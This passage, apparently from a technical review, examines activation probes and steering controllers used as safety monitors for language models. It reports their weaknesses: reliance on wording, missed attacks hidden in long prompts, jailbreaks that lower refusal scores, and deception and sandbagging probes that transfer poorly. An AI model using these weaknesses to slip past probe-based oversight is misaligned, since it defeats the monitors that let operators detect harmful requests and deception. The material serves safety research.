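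Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether real probes fail like this. They used seven collections of harmful prompts, four of harmless ones, and instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last layer's activation at each prompt's last token. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% in every combination.

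They then trained probes on one harmful collection (BeaverTailsEval) and one harmless collection (Alpaca), and tested them on three collections not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly.

| Model | Same collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
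| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

Since HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, the fall from 99.6% to 29.5% means the probe missed about seven in ten of them. A larger model didn't help. When trained on a different collection of harmful prompts, the probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

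A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. The Gemma-3-27B probe in the table flagged 20.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 16.5% of the harmful HarmBench ones. If its direction had ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, it would have flagged a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold.

Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in a prompt. Within the same collections it reached 84 to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to classify nearly all prompts in most of these collections, so high accuracy on them is poor evidence that a probe has found anything beyond vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary. Showing that would take a different experiment.

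### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that measured harm would classify the new prompts as harmless. Across three models and four collections of prompts, the probes did so for only 8 to 37% of them and flagged the rest as harmful.

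Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rephrase the innocent prompts, keeping the meaning but changing the form. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes now classified 83 to 100% of these prompts as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. They conclude that the probes also relied on trigger words, because the probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a Python process".

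The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because rephrasing makes a prompt less familiar, and the tests on unseen collections show that such probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless, whether or not it is. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts as well would show whether the probes still caught them. The false alarms on bread are harder to dismiss, and they persisted when Wang and colleagues replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network.

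The models themselves do much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models' answers were correct for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models can therefore compute whether a prompt is harmful, although the question may lead them to compute something they otherwise wouldn't.

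If a learned direction tracks wording, the safe region includes harmful requests phrased unlike the harmful training examples and excludes harmless requests phrased like them. Held-out examples from the same collections as the training data don't reveal these errors, but they can be found with prompts from another source or with pairs of prompts that have the same form and different content.

### Predicting harm and causing it

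A direction can predict harmful output even if the later layers don't use it, just as a barometer predicts rain without affecting the weather. Prediction is enough for an operator who blocks flagged outputs, but a controller changes the activation along the direction and relies on the text changing as a result.

In the two-dimensional picture, suppose that the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, and that the model writes something toxic whenever this coordinate is above 2. If the second coordinate happens to rise with the first in the training data, the probe with w = (1, 2) can still be accurate. Now the controller corrects the toxic average (3, 2) in two different ways:

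- The smallest correction leads to (2.4, 0.8). The first coordinate is still above 2, so the output stays toxic.
- Subtracting three quarters of the steering direction leads to (1.5, 1.25), and the output is harmless.

Both end points lie on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, so the probe gives them the same score and the guarantee covers both. The safe region is too large where the smallest correction puts the state. A held-out test can't show this because no controller has moved its examples.

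The usual check on a steering direction is to add it to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Even a perfect result can mislead, as Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another. The model always said yes, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong, including the inference from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on its successes and on its failures, and added it near the end of the network. When they used it only on the contradictions, accuracy rose to 100%.

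Applying the same vector to inferences that the model already judged correctly lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector pushed the model towards the answer "contradiction". Success and failure had coincided almost perfectly with the two labels, so the difference of averages captured a preference for one label instead of better reasoning. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis gave nearly the same accuracy, 44.2%.

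The same mistake could happen in safety work. A vector that makes a model refuse every harmful request may do little more than make the word "Sorry" more likely. Testing the vector on requests that the model already handles well would expose the problem, as it did for the logic task. Another check is to remove the activation's component along the direction. If the model still produces harmful output at the same rate, it either wasn't relying on that direction or had another way to produce the same result.

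### Harmfulness is not the same direction as refusal

In a chat model's input, a few template tokens follow the user's instruction to mark its end. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last instruction token and the last template token in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose these positions partly because removing the template tokens cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

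Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, both kinds of exception mostly lay closer to requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the last template token, they lay closer to requests that the model had likewise accepted or refused. The first position therefore groups requests mainly by harm and the second mainly by refusal.

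The difference between average activations at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

To tell the two effects apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is correct but also sounds like a refusal. The harmfulness direction thus changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly changes the style of the reply.

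A detector meant to find harmfulness can easily learn to detect refusal instead. If the model refuses every harmful request in the training set and accepts every harmless one, a detector can score perfectly at the last template token by detecting refusal. It will then miss a harmful request whenever a jailbreak gets the model to accept it, which is when the operator most needs the detector. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal score while the harmfulness score stays high, although persuasion attacks sometimes lower both.

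The controller's correction could do more damage than a missed detection. In a region like this, accepting a request is on the safe side of the boundary, so the controller would push a model that was about to refuse a harmful request towards complying with it.

BarrierSteer has the opposite labelling problem. Its safe and unsafe examples both come from responses to harmful requests, so the safe ones are presumably mostly refusals, and the region probably favours refusing. This error is less dangerous, but it should lead to needless refusals. Refusals of harmless prompts did rise steeply as steering strength increased. An ordinary held-out set would reveal neither confusion, because it contains few of the exceptional cases.

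Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Latent Guard detected 42 to 75% of the harmful requests that got past a model through persuasion, compared with at most 18% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. It detected 55 to 94% of the plain harmful requests that the models accepted.

Latent Guard also passed 79 to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused. The "Python process" prompts on which Wang and colleagues' probes did so badly come from XSTest. The two studies used different models, layers and training data, so the comparison shows only that these false alarms can be avoided.

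### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one correct steering direction. For a small change αv to the activation, the model's output scores (its logits) change by approximately

αJv

where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each coordinate. If the outputs are insensitive to some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

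J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, at least as long as the linear approximation holds.

Because of this ambiguity, vectors that have the same steering effect can define different safe regions. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 3) has identical effects. But the state (1, 1) scores 1 on the first vector and 4 on the second, so with an upper limit of 2, it is inside the first vector's safe region and outside the second's. A successful steering experiment therefore provides little evidence of where the boundary should be.

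Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and had classifiers score the output for the trait. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

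Outputs with similar trait scores can still differ, however. In a separate test on Qwen, the steering vector for formality moved the logits by a distance of 44, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 41. The text could therefore have changed in ways that the formality classifier doesn't measure. The test of extraction methods also compares steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both had very little effect would pass it.

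They stress that steering with the vectors still reliably shifts behaviour in the intended direction, and they call the limitation "representational, not functional". Someone who only wants more polite text can ignore this limitation, but it applies in full to a safe region, which uses the direction to measure a concept.

Labelled activations can help choose between candidate directions, but only where the activations vary. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. The real number is probably higher, because 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 such dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, the data hardly constrain the boundary, which may be too loose or too strict there. A held-out set from the same source doesn't vary in those dimensions either, so testing on it can't show which.

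### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Language models appear to represent far more concepts than that, so some directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a plane, where changing one inevitably changes another. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the cosine between any two is −0.5, so moving a state 10 units along one moves it 5 units backwards along each of the others.

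In general, the side effect is the length of the move multiplied by the cosine. Moving a state by 10 units along one direction shifts a concept at cosine 0.2 by

10 × 0.2 = 2 units

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space overlap much less. Their cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the same move shifts a randomly placed concept by only 0.16 units. Related concepts, such as threats and warnings, probably overlap more than random ones.

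Overlap also affects the detector's score before the controller acts. Suppose a threat detector has an upper limit of 1.5. If the legal-warning direction has cosine 0.2 with the threat direction, a text with 10 units of legal warning and no threat scores 2, and the region wrongly excludes it. If the politeness direction has cosine −0.2 with the threat direction, a text with 3 units of threat and 10 of politeness scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the region wrongly admits a polite threat. A held-out test includes such errors only if these combinations occur in the test data, and rare combinations hardly change the overall accuracy.

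Gao and colleagues use overlap to explain why the same steering vector works on one text and fails on another. Each text has an ideal path from its current representation to that of a fluent text expressing the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples departs from this path, which brings in other concepts that may help or hinder the steering. They prove that one can predict the size of the departure but not its effect, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector.

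Their experiments with 100 concepts on several models fit this account. If it is right, the share of moved states that stay harmful averages over texts that respond very differently to the same correction, and testers may be unable to predict which texts will respond badly.

### One facet for eight harms

Chen and colleagues tested their Safety Polytope for this kind of mixing. They trained it without the 14 BeaverTails category labels, then ran it on the dataset's roughly 330,000 annotated sentences and computed the mutual information between each facet's violations and each category. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and they scaled it so that the most informative facet for each category scores 1. Without the concept encoder, a single facet scored above 0.93 for eight of the 14 categories.

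A facet like this isn't necessarily a fault, because excluding eight harms is better than excluding one. The scaled score also shows only that the facet is nearly as informative as the best one, which may itself be weak. However, one limit has to work for all eight categories. If violent texts typically scored 5 and privacy violations 2, a limit of 3 would admit the privacy violations, while a limit of 1 might exclude many harmless texts. This problem would show up in accuracy figures for each category, but might not in a single overall figure. A facet that responded to both a harm and some harmless subject would be worse, and comparing facets only with harm categories wouldn't detect it.

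With the concept encoder, inputs that scored high on one facet more often scored low on the others, so the facets had become more specific. Chen and colleagues also masked words in texts about child abuse and measured how each facet's response changed. One facet was most sensitive to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

The encoder also improved the defence. On Ministral-8B, the average attack success rate was 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. The undefended model's rate was 56% on a slightly larger set of attacks, so the polytope alone hardly helped. On Llama 2, the encoder reduced the average to 0.1%, but it made no significant difference on Qwen2-1.5B.

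It isn't clear that specificity caused the improvement. The encoder also supplies many more features and lets the boundary bend, and either change alone could help. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 gained little because its activations have 1,536 coordinates instead of 4,096, which may make harm easier to separate without the encoder. But under superposition, fewer dimensions should force more overlap and make harm harder to separate, unless the smaller model also represents fewer concepts.

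Uehara and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each harm category on features from a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were enough for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of roughly 95 to 99%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy was sometimes lower with two facets. For child abuse, two facets reached 83.3%, while five facets with random starting directions had reached 93.1%. The small number of facets shows that the boundary is simple, but the facets may still respond to things other than the intended harm. Each polytope only had to separate the safe and unsafe examples of one dataset, and differences in wording might help it do so.

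### Do sparse autoencoder features have one meaning each?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, but its loss has no term for meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that features that mix concepts can therefore give the lowest loss. Suppose that insults and threats always occur together, in 10% of texts. One feature for both reconstructs them perfectly and adds an average of 0.1 active features per text, while two separate features add 0.2. The penalty on active features therefore favours the mixed feature.

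Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring each feature to have a single meaning cannot improve the best possible balance between accuracy and sparsity, and can make it worse. In their simplified model, how much worse it gets depends on how often concepts occur together.

A feature that mixes two concepts causes errors when they appear separately. If the directions for insults and threats are perpendicular and each concept has strength 1, a text with both scores √2 ≈ 1.41 on a feature that points halfway between them, while a text with only one scores 0.71. If the two always occur together in the training texts, a limit of 1 would work perfectly on those texts and on held-out texts with the same pattern, but it would admit every threat made without an insult. A limit below 0.71 would exclude those threats, but also every harmless insult between friends.

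Features of real autoencoders often have no simple description. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 autoencoders by having a language model describe a feature from examples. A language model then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the feature. On average, the ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would be correct a sixth of the time.

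The gap is small and absent from two of the seven designs tested, but it means that the features that matter most are less clear than the others, when they should be the clearest. Such scores need some caution, because Mencattini and colleagues found that none of the common measures of mixed meaning clearly met their conditions for a valid one. A computationally demanding measure based on language-model descriptions did worse than far simpler ones. Their check predates the ranking test, so it did not assess it. Zhang and Wang also found the same gap on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and did not need a language model as judge.

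A feature can also cover too little of a concept. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. Larger autoencoders split features more, according to *Tree SAE* (2026). An operator who limits a feature for pistols might overlook a separate one for rifles.

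In *feature absorption*, a general feature stays inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers, as the chemistry feature does on nerve agents. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the usual measure with a feature for words that start with S. If that feature misses three out of ten such words because other features cover them, absorption is 30%.

Zhang and Wang describe a related fault, *feature sharding*, in which features write nearly the same direction into the activation but are active in different contexts. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times, although the cosine between the directions they write was 0.74. Adding either direction tended to raise the score of the same next word.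 If a harmful concept were sharded this way, limiting one of its features would leave the others unconstrained.

Splitting, absorption and sharding all make the safe region too large, because a limit on a feature excludes nothing when the feature fails to activate. An overall test can easily miss these failures. If 1% of texts about dangerous chemistry concern nerve agents and the chemistry feature misses all of them, its detection rate falls by one percentage point. Only a separate score for nerve agents would reveal the problem.

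Better training may reduce splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) traces both to a sparsity penalty that treats each example separately. It reduces them by rewarding consistency across examples, without making reconstruction worse. A detector that combines many features, as the facets of the Safety Polytope do, can also catch some of the missed cases by giving weight to the specific features, but only those that were active in its training examples.

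## Does the detector stay accurate on new inputs, and on states the controller has moved?

A detector's test accuracy describes its performance on activations like those in the test. Activations in use differ because users bring new subjects and longer documents, and because developers replace the model with a newer version. The controller also changes activations, so the detector has to score vectors that the model would not have computed on its own. Researchers have measured the *distribution shift* from new inputs and model versions many times. They have studied the shift caused by the controller much less, although it occurs with every correction.

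### Poems, speeches and code

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained LiSeCo's probes on sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, then tested its switch from English to Spanish on unfamiliar kinds of text. They used 100 English texts each from a poetry collection, the proceedings of the European Parliament and a set of code snippets, and kept the limit of 0.005 on the probe's score. The table gives the average probability that the model continued in Spanish, as estimated by a separate language classifier.

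| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.816 |
| Parliament | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.607 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.931 | 0.287 |

LiSeCo's theorem holds in all twelve cases, but the relation between the score and the text changed. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese, perhaps because the probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so the accepted side of its boundary could easily include other Romance languages.

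Some of Gemma's decline may have other causes. If the familiar texts were the main test set, half of them were already in Spanish. If the model continued all of those in Spanish, the English half averaged about 0.83, and switching to poems made almost no difference. Code contains English keywords even when its comments are in Spanish, so the classifier may have scored some successes too low. Neither explanation accounts for the decline on parliamentary speeches. The test measures the output, not the probe's accuracy, so it can't show whether the probe misjudged the activations or the correction failed to change the text.

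### Attacks inside very long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on such requests hidden before, after or among large amounts of code. The table gives error rates in per cent.

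| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, using only the highest token scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention, using the best window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

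The linear probe misses attacks in long inputs because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose each attack token scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. An input with 100 attack tokens and 100 ordinary ones averages 2, so the probe flags it. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average falls to about −1 and the probe misses the attack.

Taking the highest score instead of the average removes this dilution, but false alarms accumulate. If each harmless token has a probability p of scoring too high, and the tokens are independent, a text of n tokens sets off at least one false alarm with probability

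1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.000001 and n = 900,000, the chance of at least one error is 59%. A controller that checks every generated token has the same problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses would get at least one unnecessary correction. Predicting how often users will be affected therefore requires the response length as well as the error rate per activation.

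The probe with a ten-token window solves most of the problem without long training examples, which would have made training cost 22 times as much. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. Kramár and colleagues found that no single design was best under every shift. They got lower error by sending the roughly 8% of prompts with inconclusive probe scores to a language model, which classified them from their text. That works for screening prompts, but a controller that waited for a language model's classification at individual tokens would slow generation considerably.

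### New kinds of deception

Changing the subject of the inputs can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as changing their length. Studies of such changes usually report the *AUC* (also AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to recognise deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios. They then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two about insider trading, and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

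The activations contained enough information to do better, since probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on the new datasets reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.95, even when they used only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the new datasets to search for a small subset of those directions on which the role-playing probe would transfer. With 8 to 15 directions, its AUC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation.

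Operators rarely have labels for new kinds of deception, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction and judge how general it sounded. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions gave 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset, but similar failures have been reported before. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier probes for true statements that failed even on negation.

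### A new version of the model

Developers often derive a new model from an old one, and retraining every detector each time takes a lot of work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether the old detectors still work. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a *distilled* model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

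The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, and most of the changes were gains. A linear probe's output doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weight vector w, and part of the rotation was probably in such directions.

Even a rotation that fully affected the probe would do limited damage to its ranking. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres D widths apart, then

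AUC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest model, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies D by cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to D = 1.81, a rotation of 30 degrees reduces this to 1.57, and the AUC falls only to 0.87. The distilled models did better than this prediction in all four families.

Changing the data lowered the AUC far more than changing the model did. On the base models, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Like the probes of Wang and colleagues, these probes partly detect wording.

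Other forms of training may reduce a probe's accuracy more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model as it learned from rewards for correct code, and an old probe lost more accuracy than probes refitted at each step. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probes between different models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over chance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although most pairs were inconclusive individually. After an update, a detector could therefore still recognise a harmful state even though the matching correction has less effect on the output.

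### Ranking can survive when the region doesn't

An AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas a safe region's boundary is a single threshold. Suppose three harmful states score 5, 6 and 7, three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the region admits scores up to 4. On text from a new source, every score falls by 3.5. The harmful states now score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the harmless ones score below zero. The AUC is still a perfect 1, but all three harmful states are now inside the region, so the controller does not change them.

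Tsatsos found that a threshold catching 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. If he chose the threshold using the prompts that trained the probe, overfitting may explain part of the drop, because a probe tends to give more extreme scores to its training examples than to new ones.

At its default threshold, an estimated probability of one half, the probe caught 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts on the base models and flagged almost no ordinary instructions. But it also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models that share rose to between 38 and 68%, although the probe's ranking of prompts had hardly changed. A controller that used this threshold as its boundary would alter the activations for a large share of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

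Even when a detector's AUC is high, a small change in its threshold can change how many cases it catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 57% of falsification cases when the threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and 19% when it was set for a 1% rate.

Moving a threshold is much easier than learning a new direction, since it means fitting one number instead of thousands. But the operator needs labelled examples from the new source and has to notice that the source has changed, which the theorem provides no way to detect. Inputs chosen to defeat the detector make all these problems worse.

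### The controller puts activations where the detector has no data

The controller would shift the distribution of activations even if the users, prompts and model stayed the same. LiSeCo's formula puts every activation it corrects exactly on the boundary of the safe region, where the training and test sets contain almost no activations.

In the invented model with 10,000 outputs, the controller moved 6.7% of the activations. The residual harm was 0.2% + 6.7% × r, where r is the share of the moved activations that still lead to harm. A test on natural activations could put an upper bound on r if the moved activations resembled natural ones.

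The *total variation distance* d expresses how far two groups of states differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups give to any one set of activations. If the groups have the same distribution, d = 0, and if they don't overlap at all, d = 1. Let e be the share of naturally accepted states that lead to harm, which in the example is 20 out of 9,330, or 0.2%. The chance of harm from a state always lies between 0 and 1, so its average can differ between the two groups by at most d. Therefore

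r ≤ e + d

If the moved states had the same distribution as the accepted ones, r would be at most 0.2%, and the total harm would also be about 0.2%. With d = 0.1, the total would be at most 0.9%.

For a projection, d = 1. The boundary itself is a set that contains every moved state and practically no natural ones. The inequality then allows r to be anything up to 1, and the bound on residual harm becomes

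0.2% + 6.7% = 6.9%

The bound has grown by the entire share of moved states and is now more than three times the model's 2% harm rate without a controller. Testing the detector on additional natural activations can't improve this, because it reduces only the uncertainty about e.

Even if the bound is useless, r could be low. If risk changes gradually from one state to the next, we might be able to estimate r from natural states close to the boundary. With a limit of 50%, about half of those states lead to harm if the probe's probabilities are right. That would put r at about 50%, and steering in the example is counterproductive once r exceeds 27%.

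A stricter limit avoids this problem but moves the activation further from where it started. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average (1, 1) has a score of w·x = 3. Moving the toxic average (3, 2) to the same score by the shortest route puts it at (2.2, 0.4), which is far from the harmless average and very close to the calm instructions for poisoning someone at (2, 0.5).

The inequality also depends on a moved state being as risky as a natural state at the same point, but the earlier tokens may still carry the harmful request. So even d = 0 at one layer and position would leave some doubt about the risk.

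### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt can produce. A model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so there are finitely many prompts and finitely many natural activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. The result holds for random vectors and for differences between average activations. Someone could construct a vector that reaches a natural activation exactly, but the steered and natural activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

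The theorems concern a fixed vector, while LiSeCo's correction depends on the activation, but the same counting argument still supports the claim that d = 1 for a projection. Finitely many prompts give finitely many natural scores, so a limit chosen from a continuous range has zero probability of equalling one of them. On a real computer, rounding makes exact matches possible, and Mishra and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this.

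Exact matching is too strict a test for a detector. An activation that differs from a natural one in the tenth decimal place may be unreachable by any prompt, yet a linear probe will give both practically the same score. The relevant measure is the distance to natural activations, and the experiments provide more information about it than the theorems do. On three models with up to about a billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to reconstruct the prompt behind an activation. They recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations the search failed at the first token because even the closest match was far away.

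When they accepted the closest tokens anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, so the steered activation for a harmful request still resembled the unsteered activation for that request more than anything else they tried. Yet the model now answered requests that it would otherwise have refused. A state's nearest natural neighbour is therefore a poor guide to what the model will write from that state, which makes estimating r from nearby natural states less promising.

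*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common ways of altering activations, not just steering, take them outside their natural distribution.

### Later layers pull displaced states back

A displaced activation still passes through the rest of the network. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gradually rotated an activation while keeping its length constant, and recorded what the following layers did to each point along the way. They found *basins* around natural activations, regions where the layers draw nearby points together, separated by areas where the layers push points apart.

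Finlayson and colleagues also created artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as natural ones. Natural activations grew in length as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, the change in length alone separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.965 on each of three models. After several more layers, the artificial activations behaved increasingly like natural ones, which they interpret as error correction.

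Error correction in the later layers may help a safety controller by returning an unnatural state to a region where the later probes are accurate. But it may also undo the controller's change if that change was too small to move the state out of its original basin. LiSeCo stops its change at the probe's boundary, and nothing ensures that this boundary coincides with the edge of a basin.

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports such a reversal. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer changed the probe's reading there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers made the effect last until the output. LiSeCo likewise needed control at many layers to switch languages reliably.

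Where a correction ends also matters. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving only the activation at the first token of the answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They also steered text from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each activation so that it landed at the bottom of the next basin. This method chooses the landing point by how the layers respond instead of by a detector's score. Compared with the best fixed strength, it modestly reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens, from 11.2% to 10.6% on text like that used for tuning and from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web text.

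This study and the one by Mishra and colleagues show that moved states differ from natural ones and that the network responds to the difference. Neither study tested a concept detector on moved states, so they don't show that detectors fail there. A linear probe could still score moved states correctly if the displacement left the relevant direction intact.

### Probes tested on steered states

One direct test suggests that a detector can stay accurate on steered states. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered language models playing economic games and recorded a probe's scores during the steering. In a lottery game, risky choices had a higher average score than safe ones at every level of steering. In a bargaining game, the scores for accepted and rejected offers also stayed apart.

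Simple arithmetic explains at least part of this result. Adding the same vector λv to every activation gives

w·(x + λv) = w·x + λ(w·v)

so every score changes by the same amount and the differences between them remain. A projection instead gives every moved state the same score, so a probe that stays informative under additive steering can still become useless under LiSeCo.

LiSeCo's own experiments bear more directly on states the controller has moved, and their results are less encouraging. When Gemma wrote English from activations that the probes scored as Spanish, the score no longer indicated language the way it had on natural text.

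A second probe, at a later layer that the controller doesn't modify, would be a better check. In the *Stories in Space* experiment, the probe at the steered layer detected a change, while probes at later layers correctly showed that it hadn't lasted. LiSeCo controls every layer after the eighth, so an operator would have to exempt one of them to use this check. The check would still depend on how accurate the later probe is on states produced by steering earlier layers.

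### Keeping moved states close to natural ones

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, try to reduce the shift at its source. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, and compress them to the few directions in which they vary most. They then measure distance from the average in a way that allows for more variation in some directions than in others (the Mahalanobis distance). Their rule for the steering strength α is

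largest α such that distance(x + αv) ≤ ε

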